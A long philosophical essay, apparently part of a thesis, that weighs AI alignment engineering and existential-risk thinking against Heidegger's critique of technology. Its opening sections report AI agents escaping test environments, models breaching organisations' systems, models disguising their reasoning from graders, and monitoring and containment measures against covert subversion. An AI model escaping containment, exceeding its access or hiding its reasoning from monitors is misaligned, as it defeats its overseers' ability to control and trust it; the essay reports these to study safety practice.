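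On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed extending the practice to training, after its agents had escaped their test environments in several incidents that year. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

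Under the guidelines, a training team should maintain three layers of protection, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes as alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, developers should avoid rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its tasks. They should also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, because penalizing suspicious reasoning would teach the model to write harmless-looking reasoning while acting as before, and monitors would lose their best evidence. For containment, teams should attack their own test environments to find gaps. For monitoring, they should have a live system that can alert a person on call and pause the run.

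Other rules concern the people involved. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese financial journalist 卜 reports that a different member of the team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and that the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases but cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it relies heavily on restricting what models can reach. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, OpenAI is mostly arguing from control.

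Outside checks have also begun. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but he thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess whether training rewarded such subversion, whether hard testing brings it out, whether models have attempted it when used inside the company, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If monitors could not detect the reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or in use would prove much less.

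In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, conventional safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see significant limitations in how alignment researchers have adapted safety cases from older industries. They argue that these researchers have not learned enough from established engineering practice, and call for better engineering.

### Doubts from within the field

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that engineers will not be able to learn from an AI catastrophe, because nobody would be left to improve the design. A lift maker can cut the cable a hundred times to test a lift, but developers can test an AI system safely only while it is too weak to overpower humanity. At some point they will run one that is strong enough, and their methods have to work on it the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this system to differ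 from the weaker ones in ways that no earlier test could reveal.

Anthropic's experience gives the argument some support. After its models breached real organisations' systems, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But the company survived the failure and added tests for it, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. The disagreement depends on whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually enough for the failures of one generation of models to prepare people for the next. The automated-researcher study offers little evidence on this, because all its models were far too weak to overpower anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares do not object to engineering as such. They think people could in principle solve the problem but are nowhere near doing so, which is why they want governments to stop the race.

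David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, left the company in 2026 and blamed its culture. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he thinks fixing problems as they appear will fail once AI agents act on their own. He wants a new science of controlling such agents, and laboratories that run like nuclear plants and busy airports, where redundant systems catch human errors. He does not think new laws alone would be enough. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety practices.

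Other critics think engineers focus too narrowly on the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of a model asked to write a persuasive email. The same text could be honest marketing or bait for a fraud, depending on who sends it and what the link opens. The model doesn't have this information, so no amount of training on the text can make it refuse only the frauds. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defence elsewhere, such as in systems that scan incoming email. Their argument is stronger for ordinary misuse than for cases where a model itself attacks a company's computers, because the model's own behaviour is then plainly part of the problem.

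Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that even if researchers solved alignment in every useful sense, companies would keep handing authority to AI systems because those that did would get ahead. People could gradually lose power even though every system did exactly what its owner asked.

### The version a philosophical objection has to defeat

OpenAI's leaders already deny that AI risk is only an engineering problem, so a Heideggerian who refutes that claim does not refute their position. Narayanan, Kapoor and Mowshowitz give good reasons to doubt that it is mainly an engineering problem, and their reasons don't depend on a theory of being. There is solid evidence that engineering helps with measurable failures in small models, but Yudkowsky and Soares dispute that it helps with the most powerful systems.

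The philosophical objection therefore has to work against engineering within institutions, a position that accepts most of what these critics say and still gives engineers useful work. Its proponents could try to show that technical work does not lower the risk even under good laws and honest inspection, but that is a dispute about evidence, in which Heidegger's readers have no special advantage. Or they could accept that the work lowers the risk and argue that it also does harm that no benchmark measures. Adding institutions does not answer this argument, because inspectors and lawmakers also need thresholds and scores. OpenAI's December proposal, for example, would base a limit on superhuman machines partly on how well they predict text.

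## The argument that alignment research stays inside enframing

A Heideggerian can accept that technical work makes AI systems less likely to kill people and still object to it, because alignment researchers share the outlook that produced their problem. Several authors assert parts of this argument, but none sets out all five of its steps in order.

1. Enframing makes everything appear as something to order and keep available.
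2. Alignment researchers treat human values, people and machines as things to specify, measure and optimise.
3. So alignment work is a case of enframing.
4. Nobody can solve a problem that comes from enframing while working inside enframing.
5. So alignment work cannot meet the deepest danger.

Step 1 comes from Heidegger, but some of his readers state it more strongly than others. In *Framing Heidegger*, Osborn describes life as converted into standing reserve "with no remainder", whereas Sanderson thinks enframing is dominant but not complete.

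Shakeri, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who reads machine learning through Heidegger, asserts step 2 in *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026). He holds that human values have no common scale, and that a developer who encodes them as targets turns them into resources to maximise and so misunderstands what they are. *Culture in the Code* (2026) presents a similar view from anthropology, with the example that someone who pursues a friendship for its social usefulness no longer has a friendship.

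Step 2 fits Anthropic's automated alignment experiment quite well, because Chen and colleagues represented misbehaviour by benchmark scores and even put an hourly price on the human safety researchers.

Shakeri comes close to step 5 when he proposes releasement as the way forward, using Heidegger's term for using technical devices without letting them determine how one understands everything. He contrasts this with "elusive attempts" at moral alignment. An experimental essay, *Only An AI Can Still Save Us*, lists "alignment" among the names that disguise the danger. The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, and the most detailed case for them covers a wider field than alignment.

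### Existential risk research as technological behaviour

In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a doctoral thesis in politics at Cambridge, Hecker (2018) argues that people who study existential risk take technology to be a tool, which does good or harm depending on who uses it and how well. When something goes wrong, they blame somebody's incompetence or malice and never suspect technology as such. Hecker finds the field's label "dual-use" redundant, since on this view every technology has good and bad uses.

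Tools also give people more options and save resources, which most people count as good, so more technology seems better than less unless there is a particular reason to think otherwise. The remedy for a dangerous technology is then better control of it. Researchers try to control single products by designing them safely, and technology as a whole by influencing which inventions arrive first. Heidegger wrote that people who think of technology as an instrument remain "held fast in the will to master it". Hecker concludes that, from Heidegger's point of view, existential risk research is "technological behaviour", meaning behaviour that rests on the instrumental view.

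Hecker also argues that these researchers turn the future into a "technological optimisation problem". They expect nature to end humanity sooner or later unless people develop the means to prevent it. The future of humanity then depends on the future of technology, and the two come to mean much the same thing. People judge possible futures by the technologies they could contain. Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who writes that people once died of exposure on top of the materials for a fire, and that many cholera victims must have died within sight of hearths where they could have boiled their water. Deutsch infers that it is parochial to distinguish a natural disaster from one people bring about through ignorance.

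Deutsch is right about the cholera, and conceding this seems harmless. Hecker also makes a concession that weakens the charge. The political theorist George Kateb reads Heidegger as tracing the wish for mastery to a rebellion against the world as people find it. Hecker replies that existential risk researchers don't need that motive, because they can start from the ordinary wish to survive. Someone who takes measurements because she wants her grandchildren to live cares about more than measurements.

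Not everyone in the field thinks that more technology is better, either. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to build more capable AI. A defender of Hecker could answer that stopping a technology is another attempt to control it. Heidegger would probably agree, since he thought opponents of technology were as chained to it as its supporters. According to *Im-position*, he extended this to people who evade technology or resign themselves to it, and thought it worst of all to regard it as neutral. But if building, banning, avoiding and putting up with AI can all be technological behaviour, calling alignment research technological doesn't identify anything wrong with it in particular.

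Hecker's more specific complaint is that the quest for mastery never ends, because every means of control is one more thing to control. Alignment research is a good example. Chen and colleagues needed monitors for the agents that corrected their models, and those monitors may not work as well on future agents. But such a series is hopeless only if each stage leaves as much to control as the one before. A lift needs a brake, the brake needs an inspector, and somebody has to check the inspector's work, yet lifts are very safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that superhuman AI is like a lift in this respect, but that is a claim about AI systems, which Heidegger's account of technology does not help to settle.

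### Refinement without escape

Shakeri directs his version of step 3 at methods. Machine learning researchers might reply to a Heideggerian that their tools were once crude but are now much subtler. Shakeri agrees but denies that this changes anything fundamental. In his view, the researchers have refined calculation without questioning whether it should come first.

One of his examples is fairness. Suppose a bank trains a model to predict who will repay a loan, and finds that it treats two groups of applicants differently. The developers can train it again under a constraint:

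$$\min_{\theta} L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(G_1, G_2) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers, $L$ measures its errors, $d$ measures the disparity between the groups $G_1$ and $G_2$, and $\epsilon$ is the largest disparity the developers allow. Lowering $\epsilon$ makes the model fairer on this measure but usually less accurate. Shakeri calls this practically important and does not claim it is wrong. He argues that it turns justice into a quantity to trade against accuracy, although justice may demand a respect for persons that cannot be traded for anything else.

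He says much the same of Bayesian methods, which attach probabilities to a model's adjustable numbers. Researchers can use them to calculate how uncertain the model is on its own assumptions, but the calculation does not show whether probability was the right way to approach the matter. Interpretability research, which tries to find out how a model reaches its outputs, shows what counts in the model's terms but does not offer other terms for thinking about the matter.

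Shakeri is right about the calculations, but the people who do them can still ask his question. He himself notes that some researchers in algorithmic justice already work on fair procedures, a right to human review of decisions, and involving affected communities in the design of systems. These researchers belong to the field and resist reducing justice to optimisation. Shakeri replies that their work remains marginal because institutions want the appearance of objectivity that numbers give. That is believable, but it is an ordinary fact about institutions, and a court or parliament could change it by granting people a right to human review.

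### Three senses of "inside"

The argument depends on what "inside" means in step 4. Researchers might be inside enframing because they use calculation, or because they presuppose that only calculation counts and ignore what can't be measured. Their work might also strengthen that presupposition in other people, whether or not they hold it themselves.

A bridge inspector taps the concrete to find hollow spots, measures the cracks, and scores each part of the bridge. The highway agency uses the scores to repair the worst bridges first. If using calculation is enough to put someone inside enframing, the inspector is inside it, and so are nearly all alignment researchers. On that reading, step 3 is plausible.

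But step 4 is false on the same reading. The cracks come from the way engineers built the bridge and from the lorries that cross it, and she finds them by engineering. If step 4 is instead about a different problem, the loss of every outlook except the technological one, using a crack gauge does not prevent her from seeing that problem either. She may find the bridge beautiful and speak at a public meeting against replacing it with a cheaper one.

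Now imagine a colleague of hers who sees the bridge only as a means of getting so many vehicles a day across a river, and who cannot understand why anyone at the meeting is upset. Step 4 is true of him, almost by definition. Because he counts only what he can measure, he will not count the disappearance of other ways of seeing as a loss, and a better gauge won't change that. But he and the first inspector take the same measurements and file the same report, so the critic cannot tell from their methods which of them presupposes that only calculation counts. Step 3 therefore needs further evidence if "inside" has this sense.

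The first inspector's work might strengthen the presupposition even though she rejects it. If the agency decides by the scores alone for thirty years, people in the valley may stop mentioning anything else about their bridges, because nothing else has any effect. More scoring could then make matters worse, which gives step 4 some force. But this depends on the agency, especially on whether the public meeting can overrule the ranking.

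Vaccine trials show that people can build a limit on calculation into a practice that depends on it. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to receive a vaccine or a placebo and compare the number of infections in the two groups, counting each volunteer as one unit in a total. Yet volunteers may leave whenever they like, even though the result would often be more precise if nobody could. A critic could fairly say that consent in some trials is just a form to sign, but that complaint assumes that other trials do better.

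As it stands, the five-step argument equivocates. Step 3 is plausible because alignment researchers use calculation, while step 4 is plausible only for people who presuppose that nothing else counts or whose work spreads that belief. To repair the argument, a critic would have to show that alignment research is like the second inspector or the agency that decides by scores.

Some evidence supports this argument. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out harms that nobody can measure. *Culture in the Code* adds that the optimisation approach already assumes what values are and who may interpret them. This can happen even if no researcher holds a crude view of values, because the team has to choose a target before it can train anything.

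There is also evidence against the argument. OpenAI also lists risks that its framework does not yet track, and its senior leaders can veto a training run. *Culture in the Code* itself accepts that optimisation is powerful in logistics, resource allocation and route planning, where people rarely question whether it is appropriate. A critic who accepts this must ask which parts of alignment resemble route planning. Stopping a model from breaking into other companies' computers probably does, because hardly anyone disputes what success would be. Deciding how a model should talk to a widow about her husband is probably a different kind of problem, though high marks from raters might make it look the same.

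### Could anyone notice a total enframing?

A critic might say that no such evidence is needed because enframing governs everybody's outlook. In that case the first inspector is mistaken about herself, and her love of the bridge is only another way of using it. But this is the total version of step 1 again, and it doesn't explain how Heidegger could have noticed enframing.

*The Paradox of Ge-stell*, a chapter on Heidegger's theory of technology, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. It argues that Heidegger wavers between a total enframing, which allows no way out, and a partial one. The total version runs into this difficulty, and the partial version compromises the essence of technology. Skarulskis reports a similar argument by the philosophers Dana Belu and Andrew Feenberg, who think that a partial enframing loses its force because people can see the alternatives and choose among them.

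Tobias Keiling, whose reply Skarulskis also reports, thinks Belu and Feenberg underrate releasement. On this account, Heidegger described enframing to prepare people for a different kind of thinking, and was not trying to construct a correct and consistent position. This may explain why the puzzle didn't trouble Heidegger, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to draw a conclusion about other people's research, because the five steps have to be consistent.

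Mark Wrathall, again as Skarulskis presents him, has a better answer. In the technological age things appear as ready for ordering whether or not anyone has ordered them, but people still come up against things that resist this, and they can then ask whether the technological understanding is adequate. Enframing can therefore be the usual outlook without being inescapable. A hospital manager who has spent years treating beds as capacity, for example, needs no philosophical training to notice the limits of that outlook when she sits through a night beside her dying father.

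This answer accepts that enframing is partial, but that weakens Heidegger's warning less than Belu and Feenberg suppose. An outlook can gradually crowd out others, just as a language can be in danger while thousands of people still speak it, if few of them are teaching it to their children. The critic does have to give up the claim that alignment researchers must be inside enframing because everybody is. Researchers have fathers too, and may notice the same things as the hospital manager.

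### The critics' own proposals

Søren Riis argues that the same charge applies to Heidegger's own thinking. According to Skarulskis, Riis regards thinking as a craft in which philosophers get better results by using better techniques. On this view, giving thinking a goal, even the goal of thinking differently, already makes it instrumental. Riis argues that if Heidegger's criticism of technology were right, no meaningful thinking would be left, because a thinker would have to aim at nothing and assume nothing.

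Skarulskis answers that Riis demands perfection, when nobody has perfect techniques and trying to shed one's assumptions may be fruitful even if it never fully succeeds. This is a sensible defence of philosophy, but it also weakens step 4. If philosophers can make progress against enframing with methods that share some of its character, then sharing that character does not rule out progress for other people.

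Shakeri's practical advice raises the same problem. He thinks people should treat AI as equipment, like a hammer, and not as a mind in the making, and that the alignment problem will then dissolve as a "pseudo-problem". A false statement from a chatbot would be a malfunction, which engineers would repair with better training data, improved verification and tighter feedback loops. Most alignment researchers would say this describes their job. Shakeri also thinks a person must make any decision with irreversible consequences, because only a person can suffer from being wrong. That rule may be good, but a company that adopts it has to specify which decisions count and check that its staff comply.

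Hecker's reading of Heidegger makes the advice look even worse, because on that reading, treating technology as an instrument is what traps people in the will to master it. Shakeri has a partial defence, since he denies that the tools are neutral and wants data scientists to ask what a model leaves out as well as what it predicts. He would also teach students about cases where the mistake was optimising at all, such as reducing health care to minimising costs, and encourage them to decide sometimes against deploying a model that works.

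These are good suggestions, and they don't assume that only calculation counts. But they rely on the distinction between using calculation and believing that nothing else counts. If Shakeri can recommend feedback loops without being guilty of enframing, an alignment researcher can build them without being guilty of it too. Thomson's advice to step back briefly before acting is more consistent, because anyone can follow it and then return to technical work.

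### What a sound version would claim

A weaker argument survives these objections. Enframing is a common outlook with exceptions, and some people and institutions in AI assume that only calculation counts, or spread that assumption. Improving their scores will not help them notice that other ways of seeing things are disappearing, so technical success alone does not address the danger Heidegger described.

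This is much weaker than step 5. Alignment research also may not make that danger worse, and researchers can use calculation while working against it. The word "deepest" also implies that Heidegger's danger matters more than extinction, which none of the five steps supports. Hecker thinks each side has almost entirely neglected the other's concern.

The weaker argument is still useful because critics can use it to check whether a team can raise a consideration that has no number attached to it, and whether doing so ever changes a decision. The dissenting report that OpenAI's training guidelines require would be a good place to look. The procedure leaves room for Heidegger's question if the report's writer may argue that the company should not train the system at all because it would take over something people ought to go on doing for themselves, but not if the writer may only object that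 a monitor is unreliable or a test too easy.

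## The atomic bomb, human extinction and what Heidegger called the danger

Critics who say that alignment research misses the deepest danger are ranking some other danger above human extinction. Heidegger did the same when he wrote about nuclear weapons. He returned to the subject several times between 1949 and 1955, and some of his readers now apply his judgement to AI.

### What Heidegger wrote about the bomb

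Heidegger discussed the bomb in "The Thing", the first of his Bremen lectures of 1949, which appears in English in *Poetry, Language, Thought* (2013). According to *Constellating Technology*, a study of the Bremen lecture "The Danger", he repeated the series of four in Baden-Baden and then gave only the other three in Munich in June 1950.

In "The Thing", Heidegger says that people stare at what an atomic explosion could do and fail to see that the explosion is the "mere final emission" of something that happened long ago. He acknowledges that a single hydrogen bomb might be enough to end all life on earth, yet he asks what people in their helpless anxiety are still waiting for, "if the terrible has already happened".

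He explains what has happened with the example of a jug. People fill it with wine and pour from it, for their guests or as an offering to the gods. A physicist would say that the jug was never empty, because it was full of air, and that pouring in wine only replaces the air. Heidegger agrees, but he thinks that giving a drink is what makes the thing a jug, and the physicist's account leaves that out. Once people accept such accounts as the whole truth about what is real, the jug counts for nothing as a jug. Heidegger calls this the annihilation of the thing, and he describes the bomb as only "the grossest of all gross confirmations" that it took place long before.

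Heidegger's remark makes one claim about what explains the bomb and another about how much the explosions matter. Suppose a landlord comes to see the families in his building as nothing but rent, and after some years he burns it down for the insurance. His contempt helps to explain the fire, but the fire matters far more to the families, who would rather have gone on living under a landlord who despised them. Heidegger may be right that physicists had to see matter as a store of energy before anyone could build a bomb, but the explosions, which Thomson says killed more than 200,000 civilians in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, were not a minor addition.

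Heidegger says in the same lecture that things have never yet been able to appear to thinking as things. If so, the annihilation did not take away anything that thinkers once had. He can reply that people used to pour wine for their guests well enough without a philosophy of jugs, and that science has since spoiled this, but people still pour wine for their guests.

Heidegger is more careful in "The Question Concerning Technology", where he writes that the threat does not come "in the first instance" from potentially lethal machines. The "actual threat" has already affected human beings in their essence. He denies that there is anything demonic about technology, and he does not say that lethal machines matter less, only that the threat does not begin with them.

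Heidegger openly ranks another danger above the bomb in his "Memorial Address", a 1955 speech in his home town honouring the composer Conradin Kreutzer. He quotes an American chemist named Stanley, who had told a meeting of Nobel Prize winners that chemists would soon be able to synthesise and change living matter at will. Heidegger thinks this prepares an attack on human nature, compared with which the explosion of a hydrogen bomb means little. If the bombs do not explode and humanity lives on, he says, "an uncanny change in the world will occur" (translated by Seeburger in *Nuclear Echoes*, 2025). Later in the speech he considers a third world war that annihilates humanity, and says that a far greater danger threatens precisely when the danger of such a war has gone. He admits that this claim is strange. The greater danger is that people might someday accept calculative thinking, meaning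 planning and measuring towards unquestioned ends, as the only kind of thinking.

Heidegger wrote in 1949 that the terrible thing had already happened, but in 1955 that it might happen someday. If it has already happened, people today know what living with it is like, and few wish that humanity had died out instead. If it lies ahead, nobody has seen it yet. The most sensible way to reconcile the texts is to suppose that the change began long ago and could still become complete. Because the unfinished change is ordinary modern life, the comparison with extinction has to be about the completed one.

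### Dangers and "the danger"

Hecker divides Heidegger's worries about technology into two kinds. The first is physical and social harm, such as pollution, unemployment and ever more destructive weapons. The second is harm to the way people understand what things are, and Heidegger reserved the phrase "the danger" for this kind.

Safer dams would not reduce the danger Heidegger described and might increase it, because nobody would have a reason to think about the river any more. Hecker quotes Hubert Dreyfus, who took Heidegger to fear the "devastation that would result if technology solved all our problems".

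Hecker describes the danger as a process with two stages. People first come to see everything around them as standing reserve, and then themselves. Heidegger thought this disastrous partly because of its effect on values. A hospital planner can calculate how to help as many patients as possible recover because she takes it as given that their recovery matters. If their recovery became one more quantity to adjust whenever something else was cheaper, and the same happened to every other purpose, she would have nothing left to calculate for. Hecker infers that, on Heidegger's view, people might eventually stop regarding murder as wrong if it served some purpose. Hecker finds nearly the same thought in C. S. Lewis, who wrote during the Second World War that human nature would be the last part of nature to surrender to man, and asked who would then have won.

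The two categories are also connected, because ordinary dangers help to spread the outlook that Heidegger feared. Accidents and near-accidents lead people to bring more things under control. Hecker thinks Heidegger worried that physical dangers could become so urgent that people would give all their energy to controlling them and forget everything else. The prospect of extinction is the extreme case, since almost any measure looks justified when the alternative is that everyone dies. For example, a government might propose to read every private message in the world, forever, in case someone was building a dangerous AI system. A person could fear that proposal for Heidegger's reasons and still think that extinction would be worse.

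Heidegger's habit of looking past physical harm to a shared essence also led him badly astray. In 1949 he said that mechanised agriculture was "essentially the same as the manufacturing of corpses in gas chambers". Hecker calls the example callous. When Heidegger reworked the material for "The Question Concerning Technology", he kept the phrase about the mechanised food industry and dropped the comparison. Even if he was comparing ways of seeing things and not claiming that the two were equally wrong, his description of their shared essence leaves out the most important fact about the gas chambers, which is that they were used for mass murder. A critic of AI research who uses the same method should therefore expect it to be a poor guide to which harms are worst.

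### Extinction in the debate about AI

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the concept of existential risk in the early 2000s. Hecker quotes his definition, in which an existential risk threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable future development.

Public warnings about AI have mostly concerned the first clause. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares literally mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

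Hecker notes that researchers in the field tend to think they are nearly alone in these worries. The astronomer Martin Rees, for instance, wrote in 2017 that only a small community had seriously addressed existential risks. In Hecker's view, they overlook the philosophers who asked similar questions after 1945, and the fear of losing control of technology is old. In the "Memorial Address", Heidegger described the scientists of his time as asking how to keep atomic energy from running out of control and destroying everything. He was confident that they would succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such confidence about AI, so they reject a premise of Heidegger's advice to look beyond the physical danger.

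### Is a world of pure calculation worse than extinction?

We can test Heidegger's claim by comparing three futures. In the first, humanity dies out. In the second, people survive, perhaps in comfort and good health, but they have all lost the ability to think of anything except as something to measure and use. In the third, people still have powerful technology and many use it thoughtlessly, but some can ask what it is for and whether there might be other ways to understand things.

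| Future | Are there people? | Can anyone question the technological outlook? | Could that change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No | No | No |
| Calculation alone | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Questioning survives | Yes | Yes | Yes, for better or worse |

Heidegger and the engineers would both choose the last of these. They disagree, if at all, about the other two.

Extinction looks worse than the world of pure calculation by Heidegger's own standard. He objects to that world because its inhabitants have lost the possibility of a different understanding. Extinction removes that possibility too, along with any chance of getting it back. On his account, revealing needs human beings, so without people the Rhine could not show itself as a river, even if it no longer supplied a power station.

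Heidegger's other remarks support the same conclusion. In "The Question Concerning Technology" he calls the bond between human beings and revealing "indestructible" and expects it to come to light in the extreme danger. In the "Memorial Address" he compares thoughtless people to a field lying fallow, which can still grow crops. If he is right, people who think only in calculations keep the capacity to think in other ways, and they or their grandchildren might use it, but extinction would end that capacity.

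A defender can cite another passage in the address, where Heidegger says that people would have "denied and thrown away" their special nature as thinking beings. On that reading the loss is final, so neither future allows recovery and the two are equal by this standard. But the people in the world of pure calculation may still have other good things, such as freedom from pain. To rank their world below extinction, the defender has to show that something bad about it outweighs these.

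There is a serious argument for this. Some people would rather die than live on without their minds. A retired teacher may sign a document refusing treatment for pneumonia if she develops severe dementia, because she thinks such a life would no longer be hers. Perhaps humanity could reasonably feel the same about surviving without the kind of thinking that makes it human. But the teacher decides only for herself, and she knows her children and former pupils will go on thinking after her death. Choosing extinction would impose someone's judgement about which lives are worth having on everyone, including infants and people who disagree. The inhabitants of Heidegger's bleak future might also find their lives well worth living. He could say, perhaps rightly, that their satisfaction is part of what is wrong with them, but that is still a poor reason to prefer that they had never been born.

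A more charitable reading is that Heidegger meant pure calculation was a greater threat than nuclear war, not that it would be a worse outcome. A doctor may tell a swimmer that high blood pressure is a greater danger to him than sharks, because it is more likely to kill him and he can't feel it, without thinking it a worse way to die. People can see that a nuclear war would be terrible, and they organise against it, but they might drift into pure calculation without noticing, because nothing would seem to be missing. This reading fits Heidegger's remark that the danger is greatest when the threat of war has gone, and his complaint that the technological outlook hides itself.

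On this reading, the ranking depends on how likely each outcome is, which changes with the facts. Seeburger thinks the risk of global nuclear war has "all but vanished" since the Soviet bloc collapsed "almost a quarter century" ago. He published this in 2025, more than three decades after the collapse and three years into Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Thomson is more persuasive. He observes that nuclear weapons are still being developed, and argues that anxiety about them should not fade entirely while their use depends on the good will or self-interest of parties who disagree profoundly. He also thinks that recognizing that an arms race could end in extinction helped bring about the international norm against using the weapons. Fear of the physical danger was therefore useful, although Heidegger had called people's anxiety helpless.

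AI changes the comparison again. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, extinction from AI is very likely unless governments act. If they are wrong by a wide margin, gradual changes in how people think might deserve more of the worry. Heidegger's writings don't help us judge whether they are right.

### Is the comparison itself calculative?

A Heideggerian may refuse to compare the futures at all, on the grounds that asking which is worse treats human existence as something to plan and optimise, and so assumes the outlook being questioned. Seeburger comes close to this position. He says that meditating in Heidegger's sense means leaving behind all consideration of the consequences of one's decisions, and he contrasts this with how President Truman weighed consequences before authorising the bombing of Hiroshima.

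The reply is hard to reconcile with Heidegger's own texts. He called one danger "far greater" than another, so he can't forbid others to examine that comparison. Perhaps by "greater" he meant something like "more fundamental" and wasn't suggesting which danger should worry people more. But then his remark gives nobody a reason to move attention or money away from preventing extinction. He also said in the "Memorial Address" that calculative and meditative thinking are each justified and needed in their own way, so a comparison can't be dismissed just because it involves some calculation.

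Most comparisons of futures involve no arithmetic. Parents deciding whether to flee a war compare what may happen if they stay with what may happen if they go, and this doesn't imply that they regard their children as stock.

The reply does have force against one style of argument. Bostrom and others have estimated how many people could live in the distant future and multiplied these numbers by small changes in the probability of extinction, so that even a tiny reduction in risk can outweigh almost any benefit to people alive now. A Heideggerian can fairly object that this treats present people mainly as the means to a much larger quantity. Many economists and moral philosophers would share some of that unease. But the case for preventing extinction does not depend on such sums, since extinction would also kill the more than eight billion people alive today.

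Seeburger accepts that states should refrain from using nuclear weapons and thinks they could look for other ways to settle their conflicts. But he claims that even complete success would leave the question about thinking unaddressed. That seems true, and it is compatible with doing everything possible to succeed. He also sees agreement between Heidegger and Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who published a book on the atom bomb in 1958. Both wanted a change in thinking. In the lines Seeburger quotes, Jaspers asks whether humanity will remain alive and wants statesmen who combine deep thought with practical action, so politicians could act on their new way of thinking. But in the accompanying passage, Heidegger says that no group of statesmen or researchers can direct the history of the atomic age.

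### How far Bostrom's second clause reaches

Bostrom's definition of existential risk may already cover Heidegger's worry. It includes the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential, which doesn't require anyone to die. If people permanently lost the ability to see things as anything but resources, and if that ability is a large part of what makes a future desirable, the loss would meet the definition. Someone who believed Heidegger could count the danger as an existential risk, similar to a worldwide tyranny that no one can overthrow.

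The clause in Bostrom's definition fits Heidegger's danger imperfectly because it covers only permanent losses, while Heidegger was also describing something he thought was already present and that people could still come to terms with. The definition therefore includes the completed form of the danger but not its everyday form, such as a forester seeing only timber in a forest. This is hardly a defect, because a category for the worst things that could happen to humanity should not include every regrettable habit of mind.

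The word "desirable" creates a harder problem. If the people in the world of pure calculation reviewed their own future, they would see production rising and conclude that humanity's potential was safe. To classify their world as a catastrophe, someone has to judge it by standards that its inhabitants no longer understand. Bostrom allowed for this kind of error in a 2013 paper, where he argued that people may be confused about what is valuable and should therefore preserve, and if possible improve, humanity's ability to recognise value. That is close to wanting a future in which people can still question, but he reaches this position without a theory of being, by accepting that present values may be mistaken.

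But the same paper counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity survives and never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that could feasibly be achieved. Hecker treats this goal as the counterpart of Heidegger's warning about technology without end. Humanity would then count as having failed even if it kept the ability to question and decided, after long reflection, to stop well short of such power. Heidegger would probably see that decision as a sign of health. Bostrom counts it as a failure because such a humanity would forgo an enormous amount of possible value. A reader who rejects that reason can keep the two clauses of the definition, drop the view that potential requires technological maturity, and count both extinction and the completed danger as existential catastrophes.

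### Pellecchia and Anders on the end of humanity

Pellecchia (2025), in *The Future of AI*, applies a view much like Heidegger's to the Center for AI Safety's statement, which Pellecchia wrongly dates to March 2023. Pellecchia accepts the warning but argues that the danger is to "a specific human mode of being in the world" rather than to the human species.

Pellecchia describes that mode using the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, who thought that human beings live in a world of symbols such as language, art and religion. Pellecchia adds mortality to this account. Heidegger held in *Being and Time* that people become individuals by facing their own deaths, which nobody else can undergo for them. Pellecchia thinks this leaves out other people, and follows Paul-Luis Landsberg, who held that we first grasp our own mortality through the death of someone we love. Burial is therefore central, because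 at a grave the living remain connected with the dead, and the place has a meaning that earlier generations gave it.

The main example is Jang Ji-sung, a mother who put on a virtual-reality headset and met a simulation of her dead daughter, Nayeon, in a park. The child told her that she was no longer ill, lay down to sleep and turned into a butterfly. Pellecchia grants that the meeting comforted the mother, but thinks that it replaced a unique person with data anyone could copy, and that the farewell lacked the grounding of a body or a grave. If such replicas became normal, people might come to think of death as something they could get around, and would lose a relation to the dead that helps make people who they are.

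The worry is reasonable, but a single meeting is weak evidence for it. Jang knew that her daughter had died, and the simulation ended in a parting. Bereaved people have long kept photographs, letters and recordings without forgetting what death is. The evidence would be stronger if people who used such replicas often stopped holding funerals or visiting graves, which researchers could check. Pellecchia also moves too quickly from one danger to the other. The people who signed the statement were warning that everybody might die, which is different from losing burial customs, however serious that loss would be. By Pellecchia's own standard, extinction would be worse, because the relation between the living and the dead requires living people.

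Günther Anders emphasized this point. Born Günther Stern in 1902, he studied with Husserl and Heidegger, married Hannah Arendt, and fled Germany after Hitler came to power. Hecker's thesis groups him with Heidegger and Arendt among the post-war authors who anticipated the study of existential risk. Anders shared Heidegger's belief that technology had outgrown the people who made it, and he also feared what it was doing to those who survived. In his main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956, roughly "the obsolescence of human beings"), he describes people who are ashamed that they were born instead of manufactured, because their machines are so much more perfect than they are. Unlike Heidegger, he would not treat the bomb as a sign of something more important.

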